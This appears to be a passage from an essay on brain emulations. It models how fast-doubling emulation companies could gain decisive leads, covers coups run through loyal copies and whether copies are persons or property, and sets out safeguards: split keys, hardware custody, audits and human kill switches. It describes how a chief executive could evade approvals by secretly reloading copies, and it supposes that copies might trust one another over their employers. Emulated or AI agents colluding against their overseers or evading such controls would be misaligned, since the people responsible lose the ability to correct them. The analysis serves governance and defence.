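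How far ahead would the company have to be to overcome its rivals? Shulman says that a "sufficiently large" economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others, but he gives no figure. A simple model gives a rough one. If the company doubles in size every $d$ months, and a rival follows the same path $L$ months later, the company will be larger by a factor of

$2^{L/d}$

| Time to double | Size compared with a rival one year behind | Lead needed to be 100 times as large |
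|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 67 million times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 7 months |
| 3 months | 16 times | 20 months |
| 1 year | 2 times | 6.6 years |

A hundredfold advantage is an arbitrary standard, but the company would need a large one because governments already have armies. Hanson doubts that the leader in emulation would be much more than a year ahead. A year's lead would produce a hundredfold advantage only if the company doubled in size at least every eight weeks.

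A rapidly growing company would also have to outgrow everyone outside the race. If it started with 0.1 per cent of the world economy and the rest didn't grow, it would need ten doublings to match the rest. That would take ten months if it doubled monthly, or ten years if it doubled yearly. Chip factories now take years to build, so the slower rates are much easier to believe, at least at first.

Hanson argues, in a passage that Hughes quotes in their debate, that delaying uploads would give the first adopter a larger advantage, because computers would be cheaper by then and it could make more copies at once. A government that postponed emulation without limiting how quickly companies could expand it might therefore make a large lead more likely.

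Competition among emulation companies makes a takeover of the world economy look improbable, but it does less to rule out a coup. It won't protect a country whose security services buy from only one of those companies. A head of government doesn't need to be richer than his rivals abroad to seize power at home if copies loyal to him already run the army's networks.

Competition between companies also doesn't guarantee that they will copy different people, since all ten companies might choose the same slightly better worker, as in Sotala and Valpola's example. If they all chose Halloran, her copies would have different owners and do different work but share 58 years of memories. In a crisis, the copies might trust one another more than they trusted their employers.

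### Person or property?

No court has had to decide whether an emulation is a person. Either answer would change who controlled the copies.

If Halloran's copies are property, the company can sell, change or delete them, and a copy who reported a crime would have no legal protection. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could sell her saved state to the highest bidder, which might be a foreign intelligence service. However, the government could fairly easily license, tax or confiscate the copies, as it does with other dangerous goods.

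If the copies are persons, the company can't own them, deleting one might be murder, and each could resign. But resigning might not help a copy who costs $8,000 an hour to run, because they would have to find another employer at once or stop running. A law that only banned owning copies could therefore leave them almost as dependent as before. They would also need a right to computing time, or at least a right to be stored until somebody could afford to run them.

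If copies were legal persons, legislators would also have to decide whether they could vote. If every copy could vote, anyone with enough hardware could win an election in a ward of 3,000 people by starting 3,001 copies of a supporter. If all the copies of one person shared a single vote, a million people might have as much say as one. Legislators could instead create an intermediate status like that of a company, which can own property, make contracts and sue but cannot vote. This might protect copies from theft and deletion, but they would still have no say in the laws that governed them.

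An employment contract alone couldn't settle who controls the copies. Halloran could agree to the scan, sell the use of her brain data, and set conditions on how the company used it. It is much less clear that she could promise the labour of people who didn't exist when she signed. Hanson would settle a copy's terms in advance. But in many countries a court won't force an ordinary employee to keep working, even under a signed contract, and an agreement to work until deletion looks a lot like slavery.

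The contract could still give someone a reason to watch the company. Suppose it limited the company to 1,000 copies and required it to pay the heirs for every extra one. Halloran's husband could then sue if he discovered copies beyond the limit. But if the money went only to him, the company could settle by paying him, which wouldn't help the copies. A trustee with a legal duty to the copies might protect them better, particularly if she could sue without first proving that they were persons.

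### Would safeguards have stopped the chief executive?

One safeguard is to copy several different people. Suppose that deleting a security log requires approval from five officers, each of whom would agree to an illegal request 5 per cent of the time. Five copies of Halloran who react alike would all agree one time in 20, whereas copies of five unrelated people would all agree about once in three million attempts.

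That protection largely disappears if the chief executive can secretly reload them all. If he tries 50 stories on each person separately and saves a copy of anyone who agrees, he has about a two-in-three chance of getting a willing copy of all five. Using different people also means paying for more scans.

The company therefore also has to divide custody of the saved states. Engineers could encrypt them and split the key into five pieces, so that any three unlock the files and any two reveal nothing. The company might hold one piece, and a court, an outside auditor, Halloran's husband and the copies' trustee could hold the others. The chief executive could no longer start fifty copies on his own. But the machine running a copy has to be able to read her, so anyone who controls that machine can save her again without the key. Outsiders would therefore have to control access to the hardware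 too. In the third year of the example, the company put Halloran in charge of that access.

A legal limit on copies would work best while copies are expensive, which is also when it is least needed. While each copy takes 20,000 chips, an illegal one costs $350 million a year, and an accountant or the owner of the chips would probably notice. If a copy needed only 15 chips, a data centre with 15,000 could run a thousand of them. Counting chips would then reveal little, so an inspector would have to work out what the chips were doing. Even a limit of 30 copies would allow enough to run the whole security department. Shulman suspects that enforcing such rules might require emulated police, perhaps drawn from a superorganism because its members' values would be stable. Whoever controlled the police would then have the same power that the limit was supposed to deny to everyone else.

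Outside auditors could compare the company's chips, electricity bills and logs with its declared number of copies. They might have caught the chief executive while he was still setting up his second group. They would have been little use if they saw only logs prepared by his own copies, or if nobody with the power to stop him was willing to act on what they found. For advanced AI in general, *AI-enabled coups* recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. With copies, that would help only if the suppliers had copied different people.

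The company could also keep its human security staff. At $200 an hour, 30 people would cost about $12 million a year, while a thousand copies would cost $350 billion. The staff would slow the work down, since a copy running at five times human speed would experience a one-hour human decision as a five-hour wait. The company could limit the delay by asking staff to approve only a few kinds of action, such as starting a new group of copies, changing an approved saved state or erasing a log. The staff would need a switch that the copies couldn't override, and a way to reach the directors and the police without going through the chief executive. The company would have to arrange all this in the first year, while plenty of people could still insist on it.
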